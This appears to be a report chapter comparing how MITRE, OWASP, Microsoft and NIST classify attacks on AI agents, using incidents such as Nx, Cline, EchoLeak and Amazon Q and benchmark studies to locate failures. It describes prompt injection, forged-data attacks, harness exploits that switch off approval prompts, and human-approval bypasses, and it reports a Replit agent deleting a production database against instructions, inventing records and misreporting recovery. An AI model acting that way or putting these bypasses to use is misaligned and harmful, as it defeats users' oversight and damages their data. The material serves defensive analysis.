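- Local AI Agent, a sub-technique of Machine Compromise, covers attackers who gain control of a computer through its agent, but the Nx malware was already running there.

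The label for the same step can change over time. In April 2026, ATT&CK version 19 replaced the Defense Evasion tactic with two new ones, Stealth and Defense Impairment (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). Turning off an agent's permission prompts is a form of impairment, since it removes a safeguard without hiding anything. ATLAS still had a single Defense Evasion tactic in July. Comparing reports across the two catalogues or across years therefore requires knowing which version each analyst used.

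### Detection, comparison and cause

Recording an attack as steps helps detection because defenders can look for each step separately. A company could have caught the Nx attack when a package's install script started a coding agent, or when it uploaded files to GitHub, without knowing that the two steps were connected. According to MITRE, version 20 of ATT&CK has 703 detection strategies for organisations' networks and 1,770 more specific analytics.

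Defenders have less help with the agent techniques. D3FEND, MITRE's companion catalogue of defences, links attacks to defences through the things they affect, such as files and processes. Its page for AI Agent Tool Invocation has no such links yet, and MITRE asks readers to contribute them. Matching a detection rule to a technique also does not show that the rule works well. The MITRE centre where Sundar directs research reached that conclusion about ATT&CK after examining 144 rules for Windows security logs.

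Shared labels also make it easier to compare attacks that look unrelated. The Mini Shai-Hulud worm spreads through software packages and the one-click attack on OpenClaw started with a web link, but both changed an agent's configuration. Protecting the settings files from unauthorised changes could have weakened both attacks.

Counting techniques is a less reliable way to compare attackers. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) applied ATT&CK to a year of real attacks in which attackers used AI. They question whether attackers who use more techniques, or more sophisticated ones, are more dangerous. The Nx attack gives another reason for caution, because the agent steps take up four rows of the table but contributed little to the theft, while the far more damaging theft of GitHub tokens takes up part of one row.

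Neither catalogue is designed to explain why an attack succeeded. Poisoned Pipeline Execution describes what the attacker did to Nx's workflow, but not the old GitHub default that gave the workflow write access or the hurried review that missed the danger. Whoever published the unauthorised Cline release used a real publishing token, and an analyst would use the same label whether Cline had never learned of the theft or, as happened, had tried to revoke the token and deleted the wrong one.

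The mitigations in ATLAS come closer to identifying a cause, since each is a control that might have been missing. For several of the OpenClaw techniques, MITRE recommends having a person approve the agent's actions. If there was no approval step, the developer may never have built one, or the user or the attacker may have turned it off. The person who should have acted is different in each case, and an analyst needs evidence from outside the catalogue to establish which case applies. Some other schemes, such as OWASP's lists of risks, start from weaknesses in the system instead of the attacker's steps.

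## How OWASP, Microsoft and NIST sort them

OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of common web application flaws, published a Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, maintains a taxonomy of failure modes, the ways a system can go wrong. NIST has a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. A security team that classifies the same incident with all three will often get labels that do not match.

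The labels differ because the three schemes sort attacks by different criteria, not because the groups worked in isolation. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) lists an expert review board that included Apostol Vassilev, the first author of NIST's taxonomy; Pete Bryan, who led Microsoft's; and Michael Bargury, whose company Zenity helped MITRE add agents to ATLAS.

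### OWASP's ten agentic risks

OWASP (2025) credits more than 100 researchers, companies and other organisations with contributing to the list. Each entry describes a risk to the system and how to reduce it. The codes begin with ASI, for Agentic Security Initiative. The table's last column gives the case, if any, that Sotiropoulos and colleagues named for each risk at the launch.

| Risk | What it covers | Case named at launch |
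|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Hostile content redirects the agent's goal or plan | EchoLeak |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way | Amazon Q |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | Someone exploits delegated trust or inherited credentials | None |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A tool, prompt, model or other outside component is hostile or compromised | GitHub MCP exploit |
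| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | The agent runs code that it should not have been able to run | AutoGPT |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | Hostile material in stored context affects later tasks | Gemini memory attack |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Someone forges, alters or replays messages between agents | None |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One fault spreads through connected agents | None |
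| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A person approves something harmful because they trust the agent | None |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | An agent acts harmfully outside its intended role | Replit |

Sotiropoulos and colleagues insist that these are "not theoretical risks", but their examples only partly support this. Four of the ten risks have no named case. Researchers demonstrated EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, but nobody has documented harm to a customer. The AutoGPT case also came from a security company's research. The list is best understood as expert judgement about what can go wrong, informed by some incidents.

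In a goal hijack (ASI01), an attacker steers the agent towards their own objective. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) gives an example based on EchoLeak. An attacker sends a company an email with a hidden instruction. When an employee later asks Copilot to summarise the thread, Copilot sends the conversation and earlier attachments out of the company. The attacker has replaced the employee's request with their own. In the Nx malware attack there was no request to replace, so ASI01 fits it poorly.

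Tool misuse (ASI02) can happen even when nothing is wrong with the tool or the agent's permissions. Sotiropoulos imagines a tool that accepts commands in ordinary language, such as a request to clean up old items and provide a summary. An attacker's input makes the agent treat valid records as old. The agent deletes them, then uses a permitted email tool to send the summary and the affected data to an outside address. According to the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, OWASP's main remedies are to give agents less autonomy and their tools fewer privileges, require approval for individual actions, and restrict where agents can run code and send data.

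Identity and privilege abuse (ASI03) concerns authority that the agent should not have. In Sotiropoulos's example, a coding assistant holds a powerful GitHub token for managing repositories. When it hands a task to a less privileged agent, the token leaks to that agent. An attacker then sends a request to the second agent, which uses the token to publish or delete a private repository.

### Where tool misuse ends and privilege abuse begins

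Sotiropoulos's examples suggest classifying an agent under ASI02 if it stays "in policy" and uses permissions it was meant to have, and under ASI03 if it has gained extra authority. Snyk's *Agentic tool misuse and exploitation* makes the same distinction between tool misuse and attacks that rely on gaining privileges.

In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) needed more exact rules than OWASP's to label 487 public records of agent failures and vulnerabilities, so they wrote their own. They assign ASI02 when an agent uses a legitimate tool unsafely "while remaining within its granted privileges". They assign ASI03 when someone abuses delegation, credentials, authorisation, identity or inherited privileges. A record can meet both rules.

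The difficulty is deciding whose permissions count. Suppose malware has an agent search a mailbox that the malware cannot open. The agent is allowed to search the mailbox, which points to ASI02, but the malware has exploited the authority that the user delegated to the agent, which points to ASI03. Every confused deputy raises this problem. Sotiropoulos describes the leaked GitHub token as a confused deputy case and so puts it under ASI03. ASI03 seems the better label for the mailbox case too, since the missing control is a check on who is making the request.

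An agent with too many permissions also fits both categories. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* lists over-privilege as one cause of ASI02. If an agent only needs to read a database but can also delete from it, a deletion is within its permissions, even though it should not have been given permission to delete.

For example, a June 2025 flaw in the MCP server of Asana, a project-management service, could let one customer's users reach another customer's data. Zealynx, a security firm, lists the flaw as tool misuse in *OWASP ASI02 Explained* and as privilege abuse in a companion guide. Both labels are defensible, since people could have used a legitimate tool to reach data they had no right to see. Neither label shows how to fix the flaw, which required Asana to keep its customers' data apart.

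Such overlaps are common in Kumar and colleagues' registry. They excluded 36 records, mostly about physical systems such as vehicles, as outside the scope of OWASP's list. They assigned 964 codes to the other 451, and 350 of those records, more than three-quarters, received more than one. The exact share depends on their rules, which added many of the codes automatically. One curator made or settled the original labels, a second person could see those labels while reviewing them, and their employer sells agent-security products. Even so, it would be hard to write rules for these ten categories that gave most incidents a single code.

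*Agents of Chaos* assigns each attack to a single class according to its decisive mechanism. For example, it uses its class for tool attacks only when an attack succeeds because the tool's interface was manipulated. For a compound incident, an analyst must first decide whether it was one attack or several. Exclusive classes make attacks easier to count, but analysts can still disagree about which mechanism was decisive.

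### What counts as a supply-chain attack

OWASP's supply-chain category (ASI04) covers outside components that an agent loads and trusts, including tools, saved prompts, models and MCP servers. A poisoned skill is a straightforward example, but the two most prominent incidents from OWASP's launch fit the category less clearly.

Sotiropoulos and colleagues classify the GitHub MCP exploit as ASI04. In Sotiropoulos's later account of this kind of attack, the attacker crafts data that makes a GitHub tool return text suggesting further actions, which the agent then carries out with its own credentials. The tool can be genuine and unaltered, as Sentry's was in the agentjacking demonstration. Kumar and colleagues use ASI04 only when a component is "hostile, compromised, or tampered with", so they would classify an attack through an unaltered tool as goal hijack. Checking the tool's signature, a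 standard supply-chain defence, would not stop such an attack.

In July 2025 an attacker got a prompt into an official release of Amazon Q, Amazon's coding extension, telling the agent to delete files and cloud resources. Sotiropoulos and colleagues file this under ASI02, because the agent would have used legitimate tools destructively. But the prompt arrived in a tampered release, the kind of event ASI04 describes, and that label would be more useful to a company trying to prevent a repeat.

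### The incidents in OWASP's governance report

In June 2026, OWASP published version 2.01 of its *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance*. This version links nearly every category of agentic risk to published vulnerabilities, vendor advisories or breach reports, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*. The previous year's edition mostly described plausible threats.

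Several of the incidents are supply-chain attacks. Someone published fifteen clean versions of an MCP server called postmark-mcp, then added one line of code that sent data out. In March 2026, attackers uploaded to PyPI backdoored versions of LiteLLM, a package that connects many agent frameworks to language models. The malicious code was available for about three hours, during which there were nearly 47,000 downloads. The attackers had obtained LiteLLM's publishing token through another project's compromised build process.

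The LiteLLM attack is more like the theft of Nx's token than like prompt injection. It belongs under ASI04 because agents depend on the package, but the same attack could have come through any popular Python library. The number of downloads does not show how many organisations ran the code, since automated systems may download a package repeatedly.

Two flaws in coding agents' safeguards seem to fit ASI05, because both let code run where it should not. In Cursor, an attacker could alter the environment in which the agent ran commands, so that a harmless, pre-approved command such as "git branch" ran the attacker's code. Pre-approval made the attack easier, because Cursor ran those commands without asking the user. This flaw also involved the misuse of an approved tool. In OpenAI's Codex, the model's output could change the boundary of the sandbox meant to contain it.

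Not every incident had an attacker. In July 2025, a coding agent on the software platform Replit deleted a live production database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. According to Help Net Security, the agent also invented thousands of records and wrongly reported that nobody could restore the data. Sotiropoulos and colleagues use this case to illustrate ASI10. Kumar and colleagues found 92 records of failures that no attacker had triggered, 87 of which had caused real harm. A scheme limited to attackers' methods would therefore miss part of what OWASP covers. The figures don't measure how often agents fail, because people are more likely to report a harmful accident than a harmless one.

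OWASP maps prompt injection to six of its ten risks, so one cause can get several labels, depending on what the agent does next. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (2026) argues that indirect prompt injection and the poisoning of memory or context account for every OWASP risk that targets an agent's distinctive functions. It treats the other risks as either inherited from ordinary software, such as privilege escalation, or outside the application, such as social engineering. This simplification is useful for attacks that arrive as data, but it leaves out malware that calls an agent directly, because the paper assumes that hostile material enters through something the application retrieves.

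Coding agents make up 28 of the 53 agent projects that OWASP tracks. The workflow platform n8n had the most published security advisories, with 57, followed by Claude Code with 22. A high count may mean that a company looks for flaws and publishes them.

### Excessive agency

OWASP has a separate Top 10 for applications built on language models, which includes a risk called excessive agency (LLM06 in the 2025 edition). Its three root causes are giving a model more functions than it needs, more permissions than it needs, or more freedom to act without approval than is safe. For example, an email assistant that only needs to read messages may also be able to send them.

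Excessive agency is a condition that exists before any attack, so the category is more useful for auditing a system than for labelling an incident. Tool misuse and privilege abuse are ways that someone, or the agent itself, turns that condition into harm. Sotiropoulos and colleagues say that the project had already covered excessive agency but needed to examine agent security in more depth.

In September 2026, OWASP announced a new edition of the language-model list, with updated rankings and evidence from thousands of incidents. Because the rankings change, an incident report should give the year with a code such as LLM06. OWASP's quarterly incident roundup for July to September 2026 maps each incident to both Top 10s.

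### Microsoft's failure modes

Microsoft published the first version of its taxonomy in April 2025, based on its own red-teaming, internal consultation and interviews with outside practitioners. Microsoft classifies each failure as security or safety, and as novel or existing. Security failures cause a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, while safety failures affect the responsible use of AI and often harm users or society. Novel failures occur only in agents, while existing ones also occur in other AI systems but are more likely or more serious in agents.

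A hallucination is an existing safety failure under this scheme, and an attack on messages between agents is a novel security failure. Replit's deleted database is harder to place because the loss of data suggests a security failure, but there was no attacker, and the harm came from an agent that disregarded its instructions. The permissions that allowed the accident would also have allowed an attack. In the governance report, OWASP uses the Replit case to argue against assigning safety and security to separate teams when an agent acts on live data.

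Microsoft uses "novel" for failures not seen in generative AI systems without agents, so they may be familiar elsewhere in computing. Impersonation is on the novel list, for instance, although people have impersonated users and computers for decades. Indirect prompt injection, which Microsoft calls cross-domain prompt injection, is on the existing list.

In June 2026 the team added seven failure modes, which Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* defines as follows:

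- Agentic supply chain compromise: an outside component, such as a plugin or prompt template, contains instructions in ordinary language that change the agent's behaviour.
- Goal hijacking: instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent's final goal without fully compromising the agent.
- Inter-agent trust escalation: a compromised agent claims a false identity or extra permissions, and the agent coordinating the work does not check.
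- Visual attack on a computer-use agent: an agent that works through the screen reads hostile text or images that a person would not notice.
- Session context contamination: material introduced early in a session biases later steps, although no single step triggers a safeguard.
- MCP or plugin abuse: an attacker exploits the way agents connect to tools, for example by poisoning a tool's description or having one server override another.
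- Capability disclosure: the agent reveals details such as its tools, its instructions or the rules for when it must ask for approval.

Some of these categories overlap. A poisoned tool description from a public registry could be supply chain compromise or MCP abuse. Goal hijacking is the result of an attack, and the method might be cross-domain prompt injection. Microsoft separates the two because the first version of its taxonomy did not distinguish clearly enough between how an attacker compromises an agent and what they make it pursue. Capability disclosure is often only a step towards a more harmful attack.

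Microsoft also defines supply chain compromise more narrowly than OWASP. It contrasts this new failure mode with traditional attacks that deliver malicious code. The Nx and LiteLLM attacks delivered malicious code through packages, so they would be traditional attacks in Microsoft's terms, even though many of their victims used agents.

### What Microsoft's red team found

Microsoft based the update on 12 months of testing deployed agents. Its testers exploited weaknesses in human approval more consistently than any other failure mode, and the company describes the frequency as "very high". The blog post does not include rates, the number of systems tested or the number of bypasses attempted, so readers cannot tell whether the testers succeeded in most systems or only more often than with other methods.

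Some attacks sent so many approval requests that people stopped considering them. Others exploited systems that did not reliably request approval, by influencing whether a request appeared at all. Others split a harmful action into small steps, none of which clearly needed review. In several tests, an attack went from an outside input to a serious result, such as stolen data, with no human action beyond starting the agent.

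OWASP and Microsoft would label some of these bypasses differently. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) places attacks on tired decision-makers under OWASP's ASI09, which concerns people's trust in agents. Microsoft calls them a failure of the approval system. Microsoft's label seems more useful for fixing the problem, since a company can redesign its approval requests more easily than it can make employees less tired.

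The testers also often used cross-domain prompt injection and memory poisoning, frequently together. Injection was the most reliable way in, and a single success could leave instructions in memory for later sessions. The 2025 taxonomy listed human-approval bypass, injection and memory poisoning as existing failures rather than ones new to agents, so novelty was a poor guide to what the testers could exploit most often.

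Of the seven additions, Microsoft singles out session context contamination as very effective and hard to detect. Capability disclosure made many of the most damaging attacks possible, and the testers often got the details just by asking. Microsoft says the year's work disproved some of the 2025 predictions, but does not name them. How often a method appeared in these tests may not match how often criminals use it, because they may choose different methods from a red team.

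The researcher Simon Willison warned of a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can leak data after one successful injection. Many developers use Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", which, as Help Net Security explains, allows an agent to work without human approval only if it has no more than two of the three. When an agent needs all three, the rule relies on human approval, the safeguard that Microsoft's testers bypassed most consistently.

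Microsoft recommends that software generate each approval request from the actual tool calls rather than the agent's own description. It also advises breaking combined actions into parts and requiring stronger approval for actions that are hard to reverse. These changes should help against injection but would do much less against malware that starts the agent with approval switched off, as in the Nx attack.

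### NIST's taxonomy of attacks

NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2, 2025), first distinguishes predictive AI, such as a spam filter, from generative AI. It then classifies attacks by when they happen, what the attacker wants, what they can control and how much they know about the system.

An attack can happen while a developer is training the model or after deployment. For generative AI, NIST lists four broad goals: making the system unavailable, damaging the integrity of its output, compromising privacy, and enabling misuse by getting past restrictions on the model. The capabilities are more specific:

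- Training data control makes data poisoning possible.
- Model control makes model poisoning possible.
- Query access lets an attacker send the model inputs.
- Resource control lets them change material that the model will read while in use, such as a web page or document.

These capabilities are useful for separating model alteration from indirect prompt injection, which requires only resource control. The same hidden text can count as an attack on availability, integrity or privacy, depending on whether it stops the system from working, makes it give a false answer or makes it leak data.

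NIST discusses agents only briefly. It treats them as open to the same attacks as the models inside them, with worse consequences because a hijacked agent can run code or send data out. This approach works well for hostile web pages, but not for malware that calls the agent. NIST also notes that research on agent security was at an early stage.

Under NIST's scheme, a direct prompting attack comes from the system's primary user. That description fits someone trying to jailbreak a chatbot, but not malware that uses a victim's account. The nearest capability in the scheme is "query access", which omits the most important fact, that the attacker can already run programs on the victim's computer.

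For its January 2025 hijacking evaluations, NIST tested an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark. Its strongest new attack succeeded 81 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for the strongest existing one. Repeating attacks up to 25 times raised the average success rate from 57 to 80 per cent. The model is now old, so these figures are a poor guide to current agents. NIST's advice to report results for each harmful task separately is still useful, because an average can hide the difference between sending an unwanted message and running an attacker's code.

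In a January 2026 request for information, NIST sorted the risks distinctive to agents by origin: hostile data that an agent encounters, an insecure model within the agent, and harmful actions that the model takes without any hostile input. NIST set aside weaknesses that agents share with other software, such as faulty authentication. Malware that uses an uncompromised agent through the victim's login does not clearly fit any of the three categories and seems closer to these shared weaknesses.

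### Three attacks under four schemes

The next table shows how each scheme classifies three attacks intended to steal files. In the first, malware running as the user starts an installed agent with approval prompts turned off. In the second, the agent reads a hostile web page during a legitimate task. In the third, the user installs a skill that contains hidden instructions. The classifications are unofficial, and the MITRE row uses ATLAS techniques.

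| Scheme | Malware calls the agent | Injected web content | Poisoned skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | Deploy AI Agent; AI Agent Tool Invocation | LLM Prompt Injection; AI Agent Tool Invocation | AI Supply Chain Compromise; LLM Prompt Injection |
| OWASP | ASI02; also ASI03 if the agent's logins give the malware new access | ASI01; also ASI02 for the harmful tool calls | ASI04; also ASI01 if the skill redirects a task |
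| Microsoft | Human-approval bypass, loosely | Cross-domain prompt injection; perhaps goal hijacking | Agentic supply chain compromise; perhaps MCP or plugin abuse |
| NIST | After deployment; privacy; query access, loosely | After deployment; privacy; resource control | After deployment; privacy; resource control |

The first column has the weakest matches. Kumar and colleagues would probably add ASI10, because their rule for rogue agents includes "adversary-operated agent use". That phrase describes what happened, but "rogue" suggests that the agent departed from its instructions, when it may have followed them exactly. A company that took the label literally might investigate the model and overlook the malware.

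NIST classifies the web-page attack by its effect, while OWASP's ASI03 depends on the permission abused. If the page makes the agent delete the files instead of leaking them, the attacker's goal under NIST changes from privacy to availability or integrity, but OWASP's codes can stay the same. If the agent reaches the files with a token that it should never have inherited, ASI03 applies, but the NIST classification doesn't change.

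OWASP and Microsoft sort these attacks by cause, specifically by where the hostile text came from. If the same text arrives in an installed skill instead of a web page, both move the attack to their supply-chain categories. NIST still classifies the attacker's capability as resource control, because in both cases the attacker controls something the model reads.

OWASP's list mixes all three approaches. ASI04 mostly describes a cause, ASI03 a permission and ASI08 an effect, so a single incident can fit all three. This is reasonable for a list of risks, but it makes statistics hard to interpret, because a rise in ASI03 and a fall in ASI01 might mean only that analysts had started to record permissions more often.

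An incident record can avoid this by keeping cause, permission and effect in separate fields. Kumar and colleagues separate some attributes, such as how an attack began and whether it harmed anyone. The permission field is the hardest to fill in. Kumar and colleagues could not establish the agent's level of tool access for any of the 487 records, and 390 had no information about whether safeguards had worked. An analyst choosing between ASI02 and ASI03 will therefore usually need the victim's logs and settings.

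## Deciding where the failure lies

The failure locus is the component that should have stopped the attack but whose check was missing or failed. A record of the attack's cause, permission and effect does not identify this component. Although the model requested the harmful action, the failure may lie in the software around it, since a different model might have made the same request there and the same model might not have made it in other software.

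### Seven components and their checks

| Component | What it should check | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Host or package source | Whether software is genuine and may run | npm distributed Nx releases that lacked provenance |
| Harness | Where each piece of text came from, and what is starting the agent | A start-up hook runs an attacker's command |
| Model's judgement | Whether an action serves the user's request and is acceptable | An agent obeys the title of a stranger's bug report |
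| Permission settings | Whether an action needs approval or should be impossible | An agent that reads strangers' messages can run any command |
| Scope of the credentials | Whether a login reaches only what the task needs | Cline's tokens for nightly builds also worked for the main product |
| Receiving service | Whether the credential covers this action for this requester | A payment service accepts a valid token without learning who asked |
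| Person approving | Whether they want this particular action | A developer approves a command that the agent has described wrongly |

Failures in the harness and in the permission settings are easy to confuse, because the harness enforces the settings. If a user turned off approval prompts, the failure lies in the settings. If the prompts were on and the harness ran the command without approval, or if the harness let an outsider change the settings, the failure lies in the harness.

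An investigator can fairly attribute a failure to a component only if that component had the information it needed. This matters most for the human approver. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, argues that agents produce work faster than people can review it, and that their fluent explanations can take the place of evidence. Someone who approves a command after reading only the agent's account of it has not independently checked it. Dykstra also points out that when an agent approves something, nobody is responsible by default. If one agent approves another's work, an investigator should record the human check as missing rather than failed.

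### Three questions to ask

An investigator can separate the possible causes with three questions:

1. Where did the attack enter?
2. Which check failed?
3. Which single change would have stopped the attack and still let the legitimate task go ahead?

The answers can be three different components. In the earlier example of an agent that summarises invoices, the attack entered through the mailbox, which was working as intended when it accepted the email. The check that failed was the model's judgement, because the model treated a sentence in the email as a request. But the simplest change would have been to the credentials, because a read-only token would have stopped the payment even if the model had made the same mistake.

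It helps to record whether the failed check was missing, gave the wrong result or had been turned off, because each problem needs a different repair. A missing check needs to be built, an inaccurate one needs to be improved, and one that was turned off needs controls on who can disable it.

The question of which single change would have stopped an attack often has several correct answers. In *HarnessSafe* (2026), a benchmark for attacks that persist in an agent's files, the full attacks succeeded in 25.8 per cent of 279 cases. The researchers then repeated the cases, changing one element each time. Success fell to 0.4 per cent with a clean source, 2.5 per cent when nothing persisted, 1.8 per cent after a clean-up and zero without the trigger. Any of these four changes would be a reasonable answer, but the best is usually the one that would also stop the same attack with different wording,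 a different model or a different way in.

### Failures in the harness

*HarnessSafe* altered the attack, but a test can instead replace the model to show how much a failure depends on it. *A Blind Trust, the Bloody Thrust* (2026) tested different models against malicious updates to hooks, the commands that a harness runs automatically at set moments. In three of the seven harnesses tested (Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw), the success rate hardly varied between models, with a standard deviation of at most 2.5 percentage points. The model can affect whether a hook is triggered, for instance by calling a tool, but the harness then runs the command without input from the model.

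Harnesses also control how much authority a piece of text appears to have, because they label it with a role, such as system, user or tool. Developers train models to give priority to system instructions, then to the user's, and to trust tool output least. A model that follows this order perfectly can still obey an attacker if the harness gives the attacker's text the wrong role.

*What's in Your Agent's Context?* (Li, Cui et al., 2026) examines context privilege escalation in 12 harnesses. It describes each source of text as S = (s, ρ, σ), where s is the content, ρ is the role and σ is the scope (one session, one project or all of a user's projects). Escalation occurs when an attacker's text moves from a source Sⱼ to a source Sₖ with a higher role (ρⱼ < ρₖ), a wider scope (σⱼ < σₖ) or both.

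The analysis tool confirmed 282 sources of text across the 12 harnesses, which gave 183 of them (65 per cent) the highest role. Claude Code, for example, gave that role to a project's five most recent commit messages, the short notes programmers attach to their changes. Outside contributors can write these messages.

The tool then tried 1,761 possible escalations. In the first round of each, the agent read an instruction in a low-priority source to copy some text into a higher-priority one. The tool then deleted the original instruction and, for the second round, started a new session with an unrelated task to see whether the copied text still had an effect. With GPT-5.5, the agent copied the text into the higher-priority source in 1,315 cases (75 per cent) and acted on it in 1,034 (59 per cent). The totals for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini were almost the same.

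These rates depend on the model as well as the harness, because the model had to do the copying. In Claude Code, the agent acted on the planted text in 96 per cent of cases with GPT-5.4 mini but 61 per cent with Claude Opus 4.6. The planted text contained a harmless instruction, such as adding a tag to a reply, so the models had less reason to refuse than they would in a real attack.

Two of Li and colleagues' demonstrations isolate the harness better. In one, a user asks Claude Code to build a website in the style of another. The agent downloads the other site's published source files and opens one. Claude Code then automatically searches the nearby folders for skills and loads the names and descriptions of any it finds. The model chooses to use one of them because its innocent-looking description fits the task. As Claude Code loads the full skill, it automatically runs a command hidden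 inside. No permission prompt appears, because the user has already approved the program that the command uses. Choosing the skill is the model's only decision in this chain, though a more suspicious model could still have stopped the attack.

In the other demonstration, the model did what its user wanted. A project maintainer asked Cline to look at a GitHub issue and to print any suspicious instructions instead of following them. The model recognised the attack and printed the text. But Cline's harness found tool calls by looking for certain tags in the model's output, so it treated the printed text as a tool call and wrote the attacker's files to the computer. One of those files changed Cline's settings to allow later commands without approval. A model better at spotting injections would not have helped, since this one had already spotted the attack. The developers of Cline, Codex and Gemini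 CLI have since released versions intended to reduce the problem.

### When the model misreads genuine data

Some failures involve both components. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks in which the hostile text is disguised as trustworthy data, such as the name of a message's author, rather than as an instruction.

Let I be the agent's instructions, D_T the trusted data that its tools generate, D_U the untrusted data that outsiders can write, and D_A the attacker's text. The symbol ‖ means "with the following added". The attack works when:

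LLM(I, (D_T, D_U ‖ D_A)) ≈ LLM(I, (D_T ‖ D_A, D_U))

The attacker adds text to the untrusted data, and the model responds almost as if that text were part of the trusted data.

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to apply the fix that a project's maintainer recommended in a GitHub discussion. An attacker posts one comment formatted to look like two, the second under a maintainer's name. GitHub records the real author, and the tool that fetches the discussion passes that record on correctly. The model still attributes the second comment to a maintainer and runs the recommended command. Choi and colleagues demonstrated this on Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, but did not report a success rate for each product.

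All three agents asked for approval before running the command, but they described it as the maintainer's fix, so a developer who trusted that description would probably approve. In a related attack on Claude in Chrome, the approval prompt did not identify which button the agent was about to click. It would be unfair to blame only the person approving in either case, since the software gave them false or incomplete information.

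The researchers measured the weakness separately, using 157 test cases and six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The attacks succeeded 31 to 43 per cent of the time with JSON, a common format for structured data, and 33 to 100 per cent with web pages. They then tested an agent running GPT-5.2 in AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark. Forged data succeeded in 49.1 per cent of 108 attacks, compared with 0.2 per cent of 935 attacks that used ordinary injected instructions, so a model that resists such instructions very well can evidently still accept forged data as genuine.

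The model's judgement failed, but the most practical fix may be in the harness. The harness gave the model genuine author names and strangers' comments in one block of text, in a format an attacker could imitate. Adding random codes to the names of data fields reduced the attack success rate from 49.1 to 28.7 per cent, while completion of ordinary tasks fell only from 86.5 to 83.3 per cent. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, resisted an attack on web pages because it already labelled page elements with random codes. A stricter defence that tracked the origin of every piece of data stopped all 108 attacks, but the agent then completed only 36.5 per cent of its ordinary tasks.

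### The same model in different harnesses

Moving a model from one harness to another changes how often attacks succeed, but a single test can be misleading about which harness is safer. In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) asked coding agents to set up projects whose documentation directed them to an untrusted source of packages. When the source was a server on the developer's own machine, Claude Opus 4.8 caught the problem in all 10 runs in Claude Code, but in only 9 of 30 in GitHub's Copilot CLI. When the source was an outside website, the model caught the problem in none of 10 runs in Claude Code and in all 10 in Copilot CLI.

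Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) used larger samples in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*. The platform simulates more than 50 services, including Gmail, Slack and PayPal, and checks whether an attack changed something, such as completing a payment. They ran 1,998 indirect attacks, in which an outsider interferes with an innocent user's task, and 1,878 direct attacks, in which the user is the attacker. Separate tests measured how many ordinary tasks each agent completed.

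| Harness | Model | Indirect attacks that succeeded | Direct attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.2 | 46.7% | 58.8% | 80.5% |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.2 | 35.6% | 38.6% | 78.5% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.4 | 40.0% | 51.0% | 85.3% |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.5 | 17.7% | 28.9% | 86.3% |
| OpenClaw | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 41.7% | 59.6% | 83.3% |

When both harnesses ran GPT-5.2, about a quarter fewer indirect attacks and a third fewer direct ones succeeded in OpenClaw than in OpenAI's harness, and OpenClaw completed nearly as many ordinary tasks. The gap may be partly due to how the researchers selected the attacks. They kept those that had already worked on a trial agent, and their example of such an agent is OpenAI's harness running GPT-5.1. Attacks selected on that harness would tend to work better against it. The gap also depended on the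 task. Indirect attacks on office workflows succeeded 63.1 per cent of the time in OpenAI's harness and 26.1 per cent in OpenClaw, but those on web browsing succeeded slightly more often in OpenClaw, at 27.6 per cent compared with 24.8 per cent.

Chen, Liu and colleagues' own figures cast doubt on their conclusion that harness design plays the dominant role for most of the agents they tested. Within OpenClaw, replacing DeepSeek-V4-Pro with GPT-5.5 reduced the success rate of indirect attacks by 24 percentage points and of direct attacks by about 31. Changing the harness around GPT-5.2 changed these rates by only 11 and 20 points.

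*HarnessSafe* also suggests that the model can matter more than the harness. GPT-5.6-Sol's overall score was 39.4 in Claude Code and 62.3 in Codex, a gap of about 23 points, while the models tested within Claude Code differed by up to 36 points.

Neither the model nor the harness has a fixed level of safety. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for indirect prompt injection, replayed successful attacks in a second harness with the same model and task, and found that a ranking of models in one harness may not hold in another. Results also depend on which agent the attacker designed the attack for. In *Trojan Horse*, Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026) hid malicious code in software projects and refined each attack against a particular agent. Successful data-theft attacks built against Claude Code worked in three other harnesses 78.6 per cent of the time on average, but those built against the others worked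 in Claude Code only 32.3 per cent of the time. To blame one component for a particular incident, an investigator would ideally repeat the attack with only that component replaced.

### The method applied to three incidents

The Nx attack needs two rows because the theft of the project's publishing token and the thefts from developers' computers had different causes.

| Incident | Where the attack entered | Which check failed | One change that would have stopped it |
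|---|---|---|---|
| Nx: theft of the publishing token | A pull request title | The project's workflow ran the title as a command | Credentials: a read-only token for the workflow |
| Nx: theft from developers' computers | Package source: malicious releases on npm | Host: the install script ran without approval | Host: blocking install scripts |
| Cline's unauthorised release | Probably an issue title | Permission settings: an agent that read strangers' text could run shell commands | Credentials: revoking the correct npm token |
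| AGENTS.md in the Downloads folder | Host: a file of unknown origin | Harness: it presented the file as the user's guidance | Harness: asking the user before loading instructions from an unfamiliar folder |

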